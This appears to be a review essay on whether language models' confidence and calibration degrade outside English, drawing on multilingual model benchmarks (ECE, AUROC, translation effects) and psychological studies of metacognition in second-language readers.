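# Do language models lose their sense of what they know outside their dominant language?

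## Confidence, calibration and abstention, in people and in models

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text, which for most models is mainly English. These models answer less accurately in languages that are scarce in their training data. A separate question is whether their confidence in those languages still indicates which answers are likely to be right. People who study or work in a second language face a similar problem, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people judge their own knowledge. Psychologists and language model researchers now use many of the same methods but describe them in different terms.

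Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" in English and answers "Canberra" with 95% confidence. If it is asked in Tamil, its answer may change, perhaps to Sydney. (People make this mistake too, and *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) uses it as an example of a feeling of knowing that attaches to the wrong city.) Its confidence may also change, say to 85%. The fit between its confidence and its answers may change as well, but measuring that takes many questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on the same items in English and in Tamil and found that all three changed. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points lower and average confidence 5.0 points lower, while the chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 89.5% to 85.3%.

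### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is the judging and steering of one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens split it between two levels. At the object level a person does the work itself, such as remembering a capital city, while the meta-level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down to start, continue or stop something at the object level. Someone who has found a possible answer gives it if their confidence in it clears a threshold, and otherwise searches further or gives up.

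A person's threshold for answering can change while their memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers without changing how often they recalled the right one. They also report that high altitude on Mount Everest made people give fewer wrong answers, again without changing correct recall. How often someone answers is therefore not a clean measure of how well they sense what they know, because it also depends on how willing they are to answer.

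In a model, monitoring corresponds to any signal, inside the model or in its output, that rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right. Control corresponds to what the model does based on that signal, which may be to answer, hedge, look the matter up or abstain. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as the refusal to answer and include partial forms, such as "I can't say, but I suppose it might be…". Their reasons to abstain include low confidence, questions that nobody could answer and requests that conflict with human values. A refusal on safety grounds does not show what the model knows, so it has little bearing on self-knowledge.

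The parallel is imperfect, partly because a person's threshold belongs to the same mind as the memory, while a model's is often in separate software. The systems that Du and colleagues tested return a probability for each option, and a separate program accepts the top option or passes the case on. A model's probability for its answer also need not come from anything like a meta-level, since the same computation produces both the answer and the probability. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition of metacognition for models. Some researchers use the term for any revision of a draft answer, and sceptics hold that models only imitate the self-reflection in their training text.

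We can measure this without settling the question, because we need only an answer, a measure of confidence, and a mark of right or wrong. Nelson and Narens took a similar approach to people. They studied introspection as an optician might study a telescope, to find out both what it shows correctly and how it distorts, without trusting it to give a true picture of the mind.

### What a dominant language is

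A person's dominant language is the one they use most easily. It is usually their first language (L1), but for someone who moved country young it may be one they learned later (an L2). To separate native from non-native speakers in German-speaking classes, Buehler, van Loon and colleagues (2021) asked teachers for each child's mother tongue (*Comparing metacognitive monitoring between native and non-native speaking primary school students*). In their first study they left out 18 children who spoke more than one language at a native level, because they fitted neither group.

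A model's *dominant language* here means the language that makes up most of its training text, which is usually English but depends on the data its developers choose. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch with Tamil first. It still scored at or near chance on tests of knowledge and reading, and in one exchange it gave the Tamil word for "hundred" as the word for zero. A person who grows up speaking Tamil learns many facts along the way, but a model can become fluent in a language without learning many facts. English tends to be dominant in both fluency and factual knowledge only because there is so much English text. The comparison with people is also loose for non-dominant languages. Someone who struggles with a question in their L2 may well know the answer in their L1, whereas a model that fails in Tamil may have the fact in English or may not have it at all.

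### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for its next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, they use the probability of the letter it chose. They can also ask the same question several times, sampling with some randomness, and calculate the share of answers that agree. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) samples ten answers per question. They can ask the model to state its confidence, as a number or in a hedge such as "probably". Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input and predicts whether the answer is correct.

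Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared token probabilities, agreement, hedges and stated numbers on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best and stated numbers worst. Researchers can score a hedge such as "probably" only after deciding what probability it conveys. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers mark the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase conveyed, and fitted a distribution of probabilities to their marks.

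Measured confidence also depends on the type of question and on when the model is asked. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) relies mainly on multiple-choice questions because confidence is clearly defined for them, whereas in open-ended answers it depends on the method used to measure it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures confidence once before the model solves a problem and once afterwards, following psychologists' distinction between a feeling of knowing and a later judgement.

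The main way to find out how confident people are is to ask them. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, children answered by touching a coloured thermometer that ran from blue for "unsure" to red for "very sure". People don't always report the confidence they feel. Nelson and Narens describe someone who has two plausible answers in mind but can give only one, and who may report low confidence in it because the other could be right.

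### Two properties and their many names

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80%, 80% are right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

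ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. An ECE of zero is perfect. The value depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. Grimbly uses 15 bins with equal numbers of answers, while Du and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, so their ECE values are not strictly comparable.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them can ruin calibration without changing the AUROC.

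Psychologists measure the same two properties, discrimination and calibration, under different names. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, and note that others call it metacognitive accuracy, reliability or type-2 sensitivity. They treat calibration as part of metacognitive bias, together with over- and underconfidence. In the older literature on probability judgements, discrimination is called resolution. Nelson and Narens call discrimination relative accuracy and calibration absolute accuracy. "Reliability" in Fleming and Lau's list means discrimination, but the "reliability curves" in machine-learning papers plot calibration.

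The "type 2" label comes from signal detection theory, a body of statistics about telling signals from noise. A type-1 task is to tell states of the world apart, and a type-2 task is to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. High confidence in a right answer counts as a hit, and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm. The psychologists' type-2 d-prime is then

d′ (type 2) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

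where z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. If high confidence is just as common after wrong answers as after right ones, d′ is zero.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, applied this to models by putting a factual question in one conversation and asking in another whether the model knew the answer. Of three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash had the best raw agreement, with its yes or no matching whether it was right 90.7% of the time, but the lowest d′, 0.68. By the published ratios, it answered yes for about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. Its raw agreement was high because it was usually right and nearly always answered yes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw agreement of only 81.9% but a d′ of 0.95, because it answered yes for about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of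 those it got wrong.

Type-2 d′ assumes that confidence after right answers and confidence after wrong ones both follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau explain that this assumption generally fails, so the measure is still affected by an overall tendency to be confident. They prefer AUROC, which makes no such assumption. They have a similar criticism of gamma, a rank correlation between confidence and correctness that is very common in memory research. Buehler and colleagues report gamma and a simpler measure, average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

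### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in English and gets 80 right, with a mean confidence of 80%. In another language it gets 60 of the same questions right, with a mean confidence of 70%. Du and colleagues summarise this shift as the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, which here is −10 − (−20) = +10, so overconfidence has grown by ten points.

These totals are consistent with discrimination being unchanged or entirely lost. Suppose the model uses only two levels of confidence, 90% and 40%. In English it gives 80 answers at 90%, of which 72 are right, and 20 at 40%, of which 8 are right. Each level matches its success rate, so ECE is zero, and AUROC is 75%. In the other language it gives 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 40%, for a mean confidence of 70%, and 60 of the 100 answers are right. If 48 of the right answers are at the higher level and 12 at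 the lower, both levels are ten points too high, but AUROC is still 75%. If the split is 36 and 24, the model is right 60% of the time at either level, so its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

| | Right out of 100 | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy if it answers only at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 80% | 0 points | 75% | 90% |
| Other language, sorting intact | 60 | 70% | 10 points | 75% | 80% |
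| Other language, sorting lost | 60 | 70% | 26 points | 50% | 60% |
| Always 60% confident | 60 | 60% | 0 points | 50% | does not apply |

The last column shows the effect of abstention. Declining the 40 doubtful questions raises accuracy on the questions answered from 60% to 80% if the sorting is intact, but doesn't raise it if the sorting is lost.

Relabelling each confidence level with its true success rate corrects the scale. Where the sorting is intact, 90% becomes 80% and 40% becomes 30%, ECE drops to zero, and the model is as useful as its accuracy allows. Where the sorting is lost, both levels become 60%, which gives the model in the bottom row: its confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE alone does not reveal that its confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

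Confidence can also be poorly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who gets 60% of a quiz right, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her ECE is 38 points, but her AUROC is 100%, and anyone who noticed the pattern could tell which of her answers were right. Scores that combine the two properties can rank these cases in the wrong order. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. Hers is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.24 of the model that always says 60%.

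If accuracy drops while confidence stays the same, calibration error (ECE) rises, even though the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Rescaling the confidence scores with a few hundred marked answers in the language can largely correct this. A loss of discrimination means that the model's sense of what it knows has weakened, and rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can't restore it.

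### Harder questions weaken the signal too

Discrimination also depends on how hard the questions are, so finding that it has weakened does not explain why. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person guessing between two options. Half the guesses are right, but only by luck, so the person cannot tell by introspection which ones they are. Something similar happens to models in English, where AUROC was only 54% on the hardest tenth of the questions that Grimbly used. If translation into a scarce language makes every question harder for the model, AUROC will tend to fall even if the model judges its own answers just as well as it would on equally hard questions in English.

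Psychologists deal with this using a measure called meta-d′. It estimates, from a person's confidence ratings, how much evidence an ideal judge of their own answers would have needed to produce those ratings. Dividing it by the ordinary d′ for the task gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence that went into the answers, and 0.7 means that they use 70% of it. Researchers have begun to compute such ratios for models, in one case by turning multiple-choice items into two-way choices, though Liu and colleagues note that the approach is hard to extend to open-ended answers.

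Grimbly instead compares languages on questions of equal difficulty, measured by how often other models get the English version wrong. This does not fully separate the explanations, because the African-language versions were still harder for the models at almost every level of difficulty.

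## How much accuracy and confidence part outside English

To measure how language affects a model's confidence, researchers need to ask the same questions in each language. In nearly all the studies below, they translated an English test to get parallel items, questions that match one for one across languages. The results consistently show that models are less accurate outside English and that their confidence rarely falls by the same amount. The results differ on how much discrimination suffers, partly because of the tests used.

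### Early studies

The first measurements came from models that sort text into categories. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two such models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of a task and then tested them in other languages. Both models support about 100 languages. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. ECE was higher for languages with less training text (a correlation of −0.80) and for languages whose grammar is less like that of English (−0.88). XNLI has only 15 languages, so it is hard to tell which factor matters more.

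Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found much the same in five models that answer questions about a passage. The share of wrong answers rose from about a third in English to 56% in other languages, an increase of 23 percentage points. ECE rose by 11 points, from 7.3% to 18%. They stress the relative increases, 145% for ECE and only 70% for errors, but these differ largely because the English ECE was so small.

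*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported AUROC as well as ECE for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, using three ways of measuring confidence. GPT-3.5's ECE was 23% in English and 41% in Thai. Its AUROC was 68.7% in English and between 67.9% and 70.8% in the other languages. In these figures, calibration varied by language but discrimination hardly did. Later studies that covered more languages found otherwise.

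### Eight open models on exam questions

*Beyond the Final Layer* covers eight models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers used two tests translated by people. MMMLU has exam questions on many subjects in 15 languages, and Belebele has questions about short passages in 122 language varieties. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the question's language. The MMMLU results, in per cent, were as follows.

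| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

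AUROC was lower outside English for every model, by 6 to 16 points. ECE was higher for every model except Olmo3, which was so badly calibrated in English that it had little room to get worse. Olmo3's AUROC still dropped from 65% to 56%.

Qwen3 has the smallest rise in ECE outside English, 1.6 points compared with 5.5 for its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Its developers trained it on text in 119 languages, up from 29 for Qwen2.5, and *Beyond the Final Layer* presents the smaller rise as a sign that wider language coverage narrows the gap. The gap narrowed only for ECE, though. Qwen3 has a higher AUROC than Qwen2.5 in every language group, but it loses 8.9 points outside English, compared with 8.1 for Qwen2.5.

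How much LLaMA3 loses depends on the language. Its AUROC was 71% to 72% in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, but 58% to 62% in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. On Belebele, its AUROC in a language correlated at 0.66 with that language's share of web pages. The study used web pages as a stand-in for LLaMA3's training data because Meta has not published the data's exact make-up.

#### A low ECE in Yoruba

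In Yoruba, LLaMA3's ECE was only 8.2%, the lowest of any language except English, but its AUROC was 58.0%, among the worst. It answered 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 29.4%. Like the imaginary model that is always 60% confident, it could have a low ECE whether or not its confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

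LLaMA3's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in Yoruba, averaging 31.5% on right answers and 28.7% on wrong ones, a difference of 2.8 points. In English the averages were 68.0% and 44.2%, a difference of 23.8 points. Portuguese had a slightly worse ECE than Yoruba, at 10.5%, but much better discrimination, with an AUROC of 71%. Ranking by ECE would therefore put Yoruba ahead of Portuguese, even though the model's confidence is much more useful in Portuguese.

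#### Underconfident LLaMA3, overconfident Aya

LLaMA3 was underconfident on these questions, although people often describe the problem as overconfidence. Its accuracy fell from 61% in English to 41% in the other languages, and its average confidence fell further, from 59% to 34.5%. Aya, a model designed for many languages from the start, was overconfident in all of them, including English. On MMMLU, its confidence averaged 77% across languages and its accuracy 49%. Outside English, Aya had both a higher ECE and a higher AUROC than LLaMA3, so its confidence scores were less accurate as probabilities but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

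LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English on average, but this was not true of every language. Confidence was 19 points below accuracy in Japanese and 11 points below in Korean and German. In Swahili and Bengali the two were within a point, and in Yoruba confidence was slightly too high. The ECE in Swahili was still 24%, so the model must have been far too confident on some questions and far too unsure on others, and these errors cancelled in the average.

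The direction also depends on the kind of answer. The researchers gave LLaMA3 trivia questions and school mathematics problems to answer in its own words, and measured its confidence in four ways. Average ECE across the four measures on the mathematics problems was 15% in English and 30% in other languages. In Bengali, the model solved 18% of the problems, and ECE based on the probabilities of the tokens it wrote was 69%. Underconfidence can account for at most 18 points of that, so the model must have been very overconfident. One likely reason is that most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict from the ones before, even when the solution is wrong. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as its confidence, ECE was almost the same in English (11.0%) and other languages (12.6%).

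#### Scores below chance

Some of the MMMLU scores are too low to reflect knowledge. LLaMA3 got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, about what guessing would give, but 43.0% of the Japanese ones. Aya got 52.2% in Chinese. LLaMA3's average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%. If the probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, the most likely one must have at least 25%, so some of the probability probably went to tokens other than the four letters. The model may have given many correct answers in a form that the scoring missed.

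Other models scored far below chance, the accuracy a model would get by guessing a letter for every question. DeepSeek scored 1.1% in Korean and Qwen2.5 scored 2.0% in Yoruba. Mistral scored 0.1% in Bengali, or one right answer in 1,000, and its published AUROC for Bengali depends on that single answer.

These failures change some of the averages in the table. LLaMA3's barely change without Chinese, with ECE at about 22% and AUROC at about 65%. Mistral scored below 20% in seven of its 14 languages other than English. Leaving those seven out lowers its average ECE outside English from 34% to 26%, compared with 24% in English, and raises its AUROC from 64% to 69%, compared with 74% in English. Leaving them out probably understates Mistral's true loss, since they include languages in which it is likely to be weak. But about half of the fall in its AUROC, and most of the rise in its ECE, came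 from languages in which the test did not work properly.

### Larger models on matched questions

Du and colleagues studied 25 larger and newer models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, that developers had fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. The models came from the top of a leaderboard that ranks models almost entirely on their performance in English. The study compared results on 1,880 English items with results on 23,746 matching items in 13 other languages. The tasks included answering exam questions, working out what a user wants and judging whether a request is harmful.

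Accuracy was lower than in English in all 325 combinations of model and language. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. In English, average confidence was only 0.4 points above accuracy. Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations. The table gives the changes for nine of the languages, averaged over the 25 models. The two AUROC columns compare the same questions in English and in translation.

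| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | AUROC in English (%) | AUROC in the language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 88.2 | 85.6 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 89.7 | 86.7 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
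| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 89.0 | 87.7 |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 88.9 | 86.7 |

Discrimination fell in all 13 languages, by an average of 2.2 points, far less than in the smaller models. The AUROC of 85% in Tamil is still higher than any of the eight smaller models reached on MMMLU in English. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell what explains these gaps. Du and colleagues' models are bigger, their developers trained them to give usable probabilities, and the questions were easier for them, with English accuracy around 90%.

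The loss of AUROC does not closely follow the loss of accuracy. In Spanish, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and AUROC by 2.9, while in Arabic they fell by 4.1 and 1.4. If translation weakened discrimination only by making the questions harder, the two losses should be more closely related. But the evidence is thin, because each benchmark supplied at most 100 items per language and Du and colleagues give no margin of error for AUROC. Differences of a point or two between languages may be noise.

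How much accuracy the 25 models lost in Tamil depended on which of a few base models developers had built them from. The eight built from Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7, so no model's loss was close to the average of 7.8. Overconfidence in Tamil rose by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 group, compared with 1.5 points for models built from Gemma 4. In German, Spanish and Malay, the base model made little difference.

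Whether these models look better or worse calibrated outside English can depend on how ECE is averaged. When the researchers computed ECE for each of 17 types of task and took the mean, it was 7.2% in English and 9.8% in Thai. When they pooled all the answers in a language first, it was 5.2% in English and 4.1% on average in the other languages. Pooling lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another in the same confidence bin, and the amount of cancelling can differ between languages.

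### The tasks on which confidence lags

Accuracy fell most on knowledge questions, by 6.5 points on average, while confidence fell by 3.3. On inference and sentiment tasks, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and confidence by 2.2. On safety tasks, in which the model judges whether a text is toxic or a request is harmful, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. Overconfidence grew most on safety tasks in Swahili, by 11.6 points, and on knowledge questions in Tamil, by 8.4.

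In reasoning, which includes school mathematics, everyday cause and effect, and logic puzzles, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. Some of these tests were easy for the models in English, where they got at least 99.9% right on two of them. On Cross-LogiQA, a set of human-translated logic puzzles, accuracy fell by 2.7 points but confidence by only 1.4, about the same ratio as in the whole study. Du and colleagues report AUROC by language and not by task, so their results show that average confidence in reasoning fell as much as accuracy, but not whether the models could still pick out their mistakes.

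Models identified the topic of a text almost as well in other languages as in English, with accuracy down by 0.1 points and confidence unchanged. A model can name the topic from a few words it recognises. Deciding what a sentence implies, or whether it is insulting, requires a better understanding of the language. The toxicity test was hard even in English, where accuracy was 57%. Accuracy was 37 points lower on the human-translated Swahili items.

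Very small models also have trouble with knowledge questions. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with larger ones of 3 to 4 billion, and gave both the same questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They tested whether the smaller model's low confidence identified the errors that the larger one would correct. The average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.71 on topic classification, which is fairly good, 0.61 on reading comprehension, and only 0.51 on questions of knowledge and reasoning. The test is stricter than ordinary AUROC because low confidence does not count as correct when both models get the question wrong, and even the larger models were right less than 30% of the time on the knowledge questions. The scores also average over all four languages, including English, so they don't show whether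 the weakness on knowledge and reasoning is worse outside English.

### Who translated the questions

Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of their non-English items, to fill gaps in existing tests. Accuracy was 0.6 points lower than in English on those items and 4.1 points lower on items that people had translated or written.

In that comparison, the translator varied along with the task and the language, so the researchers ran a more controlled one. They took 100 questions per language from Belebele and 100 from XNLI, and gave all 25 models each question in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

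| | English | Language model's translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI, accuracy | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

Replacing the human translations with a language model's removed more than half of the apparent accuracy loss outside English on XNLI, and about three quarters of it on Belebele. The largest losses shrank the most. In Tamil on Belebele, the loss fell from 15.3 points to 6.2. Overconfidence also shrank. In Vietnamese on XNLI, confidence was 8.2 points above accuracy with the human translation and 2.4 points above with the language model's.

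Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translation stays close to the English wording, which makes it easy for another model to follow. People who ask questions in Tamil don't phrase them like translated English. If Du and colleagues are right, tests translated by a language model would understate the gap that users will encounter. Their own overall averages would understate it too, because they include such items.

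Human translations may also contain mistakes that make some questions harder even for a fluent speaker. The researchers removed 237 misaligned items from one translated test and two known translation errors from another. Any mistakes that remain would make human-translated tests overstate the gap. Scores from fluent speakers on both versions would help to separate the explanations, but the experiment had none. It also used only one translating model and two benchmarks. Machine translation does not always make questions easier. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points on items that the benchmark makers had translated by machine, a larger drop than on the human translations, though these items came from different tasks.

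The effect may help explain why Xue and colleagues found AUROC so steady across languages. They had GPT-4 translate all their questions, then dropped any whose five versions didn't match in meaning, which removed 38% of the trivia questions. The remaining questions were probably those that differed least from English. Human translators produced the questions in *Beyond the Final Layer*, where AUROC fell by much more.

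### The strongest closed models

All the 2026 results above come from open-weight models. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public measurement of how calibration or discrimination changes with language in the strongest closed models. Developers test these models in many languages but publish mostly accuracy figures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of more than 200 pages describing the models and their tests, notes that output quality varies by language. It reports multilingual performance on GMMLU and MILU, which measure knowledge and understanding through exam questions, but has no section on calibration by language. A reader's summary on Hacker News of the *System Card* for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 lists scores of 93.2% on GMMLU and 92.9% on MILU. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, OpenAI had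 professional translators put an exam benchmark into 13 languages for GPT-5. This avoids the problem of machine translation, but the test Slator describes also compared accuracy.

Scores this high limit how overconfident a model can be on average. If a model is right 93% of the time, its average confidence can be at most 7 points too high, even if it is certain of every answer. This limit applies to the average over all the languages in a test, so the gap can be wider in the weakest ones. It also doesn't limit overconfidence on questions that are hard for the model.

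The closest thing to a measurement on hard questions is Anthropic's test of multilingual factual hallucinations in Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the test covered 12 languages and drew its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language at the time. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. That leaves about a third answered correctly, so the model was right nearly three-quarters of the time when it gave an answer.

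The summary calls this "well-calibrated rather than overconfident", but the figures can't establish that. They pool all 12 languages, so the total could hide a language in which the model was often wrong. They also don't show which of the questions it declined it would have got right. A cautious model that declined questions more or less at random would give few wrong answers too. How readily a model answers can also change between versions. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did, and Anthropic reports that it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones as a result.

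## How well people judge their own knowledge in a second language

Psychologists have studied language and self-knowledge in two ways. Some compare bilinguals with monolinguals to find out whether knowing two languages makes people better judges of their own performance. Others test the same people in their L1 and their L2 to find out whether their judgement gets worse in the weaker language. Only the second comparison matches the studies of models, which test the same model in different languages. The two comparisons can give different answers, because a bilingual might judge their own performance more accurately than most monolinguals do, but less accurately in their L2 than in their L1.

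### Being bilingual and using a second language

Studies comparing bilinguals with monolinguals have given conflicting results. In *A bilingual disadvantage in metacognitive processing* (2016), Folke and colleagues gave young adults a visual task with confidence ratings and found lower metacognitive efficiency in the bilinguals. Ordin, Polyanskaya and their colleagues, however, found that Basque-Spanish bilinguals were better than Spanish monolinguals at judging their own answers about an invented language.

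Polyanskaya and Ordin (2026), in *Sociolinguistic Context Constrains Bilingual Advantages in Metacognition*, then tested students at a German university: 40 monolinguals, 35 speakers of German and Turkish, and 35 speakers of German and a Slavic language. The three tasks used invented words, sounds and grammar. The German–Turkish group had lower metacognitive efficiency than the monolinguals, and the German–Slavic group had no advantage on any task. When students judged how well they had done on a whole task, the bilinguals tended to be more accurate, but only one of the six comparisons with monolinguals was statistically significant. Polyanskaya and Ordin suspect that a language's social standing matters. Basque is an official language that people use in schools and public offices, while people in Germany speak Turkish mostly at home and in their community. These experiments all used a made-up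 language, so they don't show whether someone weaker in Turkish than in German judges their own answers less accurately in Turkish.

### How far confidence falls

Temelman-Yogev, Katzir and Prior (2020), in *Monitoring comprehension in a foreign language*, used a format close to that of the model studies. They tested Israeli undergraduates who spoke Hebrew as their first language and had studied English since about age eight. Each student read three short texts in each language and answered five multiple-choice questions per text, with the text still available. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 25% (guessing) to 100%. Among the 127 students in the main results, accuracy was 10.7 points lower in English than in Hebrew, and average confidence was 9.0 points lower. The students were overconfident by about 7 points in Hebrew and 9 in English, but this difference was not statistically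 significant.

The researchers used different texts in each language, choosing simpler ones in English so that students would score about the same in both. Scores were similar in a pilot, but in the main study the gap was still nearly 11 points. It would probably have been wider if the students had read the same material in both languages, and the study can't show whether the difference in their confidence would have widened as much.

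*Self-regulated learning strategies in L1 and L2 reading* (Reyes, Morales and Bajo, 2024) used the same material in both languages: 20 English texts of about 140 words and their Spanish versions. Each Spanish student read ten of the texts in English and the other ten in Spanish. Students read a text for three minutes, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to remember its content, and then answered three questions in their own words. Psychologists call this rating a judgement of learning. It differs from confidence in an answer because the student gives it before seeing the questions.

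The first experiment had 65 students with intermediate English. The second had 23 students with better English and 24 with weaker English. The table compares their results with those of the Hebrew speakers. "Confidence" is the average rating of answers for the Hebrew speakers and the average prediction for the Spanish speakers. The last column shows the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, the same measure that Du and colleagues used for models.

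| Readers | Accuracy, L1 | Accuracy, L2 | Confidence, L1 | Confidence, L2 | Growth in overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 Hebrew speakers | 80.1% | 69.4% | 87.4% | 78.4% | +1.7 |
| 65 Spanish speakers, intermediate English | 71% | 65% | 68.8% | 61.6% | −1.2 |
| 23 Spanish speakers, better English | 66% | 67% | 62.0% | 61.5% | −1.5 |
| 24 Spanish speakers, weaker English | 63% | 35% | 65.3% | 49.4% | +12.1 |

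In the first three groups, confidence changed by about as much as accuracy. In the group with weaker English, recall fell by 28 points and predictions by only 16, so overconfidence rose from about 2 points to about 14. Reyes and colleagues conclude that these students monitored their learning correctly, because they expected to remember less in English and did. But the students underestimated the drop. Their predictions fell 57% as far as their recall, which is close to the average of 51% for Du and colleagues' models.

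The figure of 12 points is approximate, because a rating of how likely someone is to remember a text is not quite a forecast of their score on three questions. The students also had to answer in the language of the text. A student who understood an English passage but couldn't put the answer into English got no marks, which lowered their recall score even if they had correctly judged how much they had learned.

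There is another sign that the 24 students with weaker English judged the effect of English poorly. In the first experiment, students who predicted a larger drop in English tended to have one (a correlation of 0.6). Among these 24, those who predicted a larger drop tended to have a smaller one (−0.43). Perhaps the students who noticed the difficulty worked harder, but with so few students the result could also be chance.

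People can be less confident about their memory in a second language even when it is no less accurate. Reyes, Morales and Bajo (2023), in *Judgments of learning in bilinguals*, ran three experiments with 36, 38 and 41 Spanish students, who studied words in Spanish and English, predicted how well they would remember them, and later tried to pick them out from among new words. When the students rated words one at a time, their average predictions were similar in both languages. When they rated whole lists of six words, they gave Spanish lists 64.4 and English lists 59.3, but then recognised the English words slightly better. Their d′, which measures how well they told studied words from new ones, was 2.4 for English and 2.2 for Spanish.

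The advantage for English came from students who studied the English lists first. Reyes and colleagues suggest that the students may have paid more attention to words they expected to forget, and that L2 words may stand out more in memory because they are less familiar. Recognising a common word requires much less English than recalling the content of a passage, so a weak L2 could interfere less.

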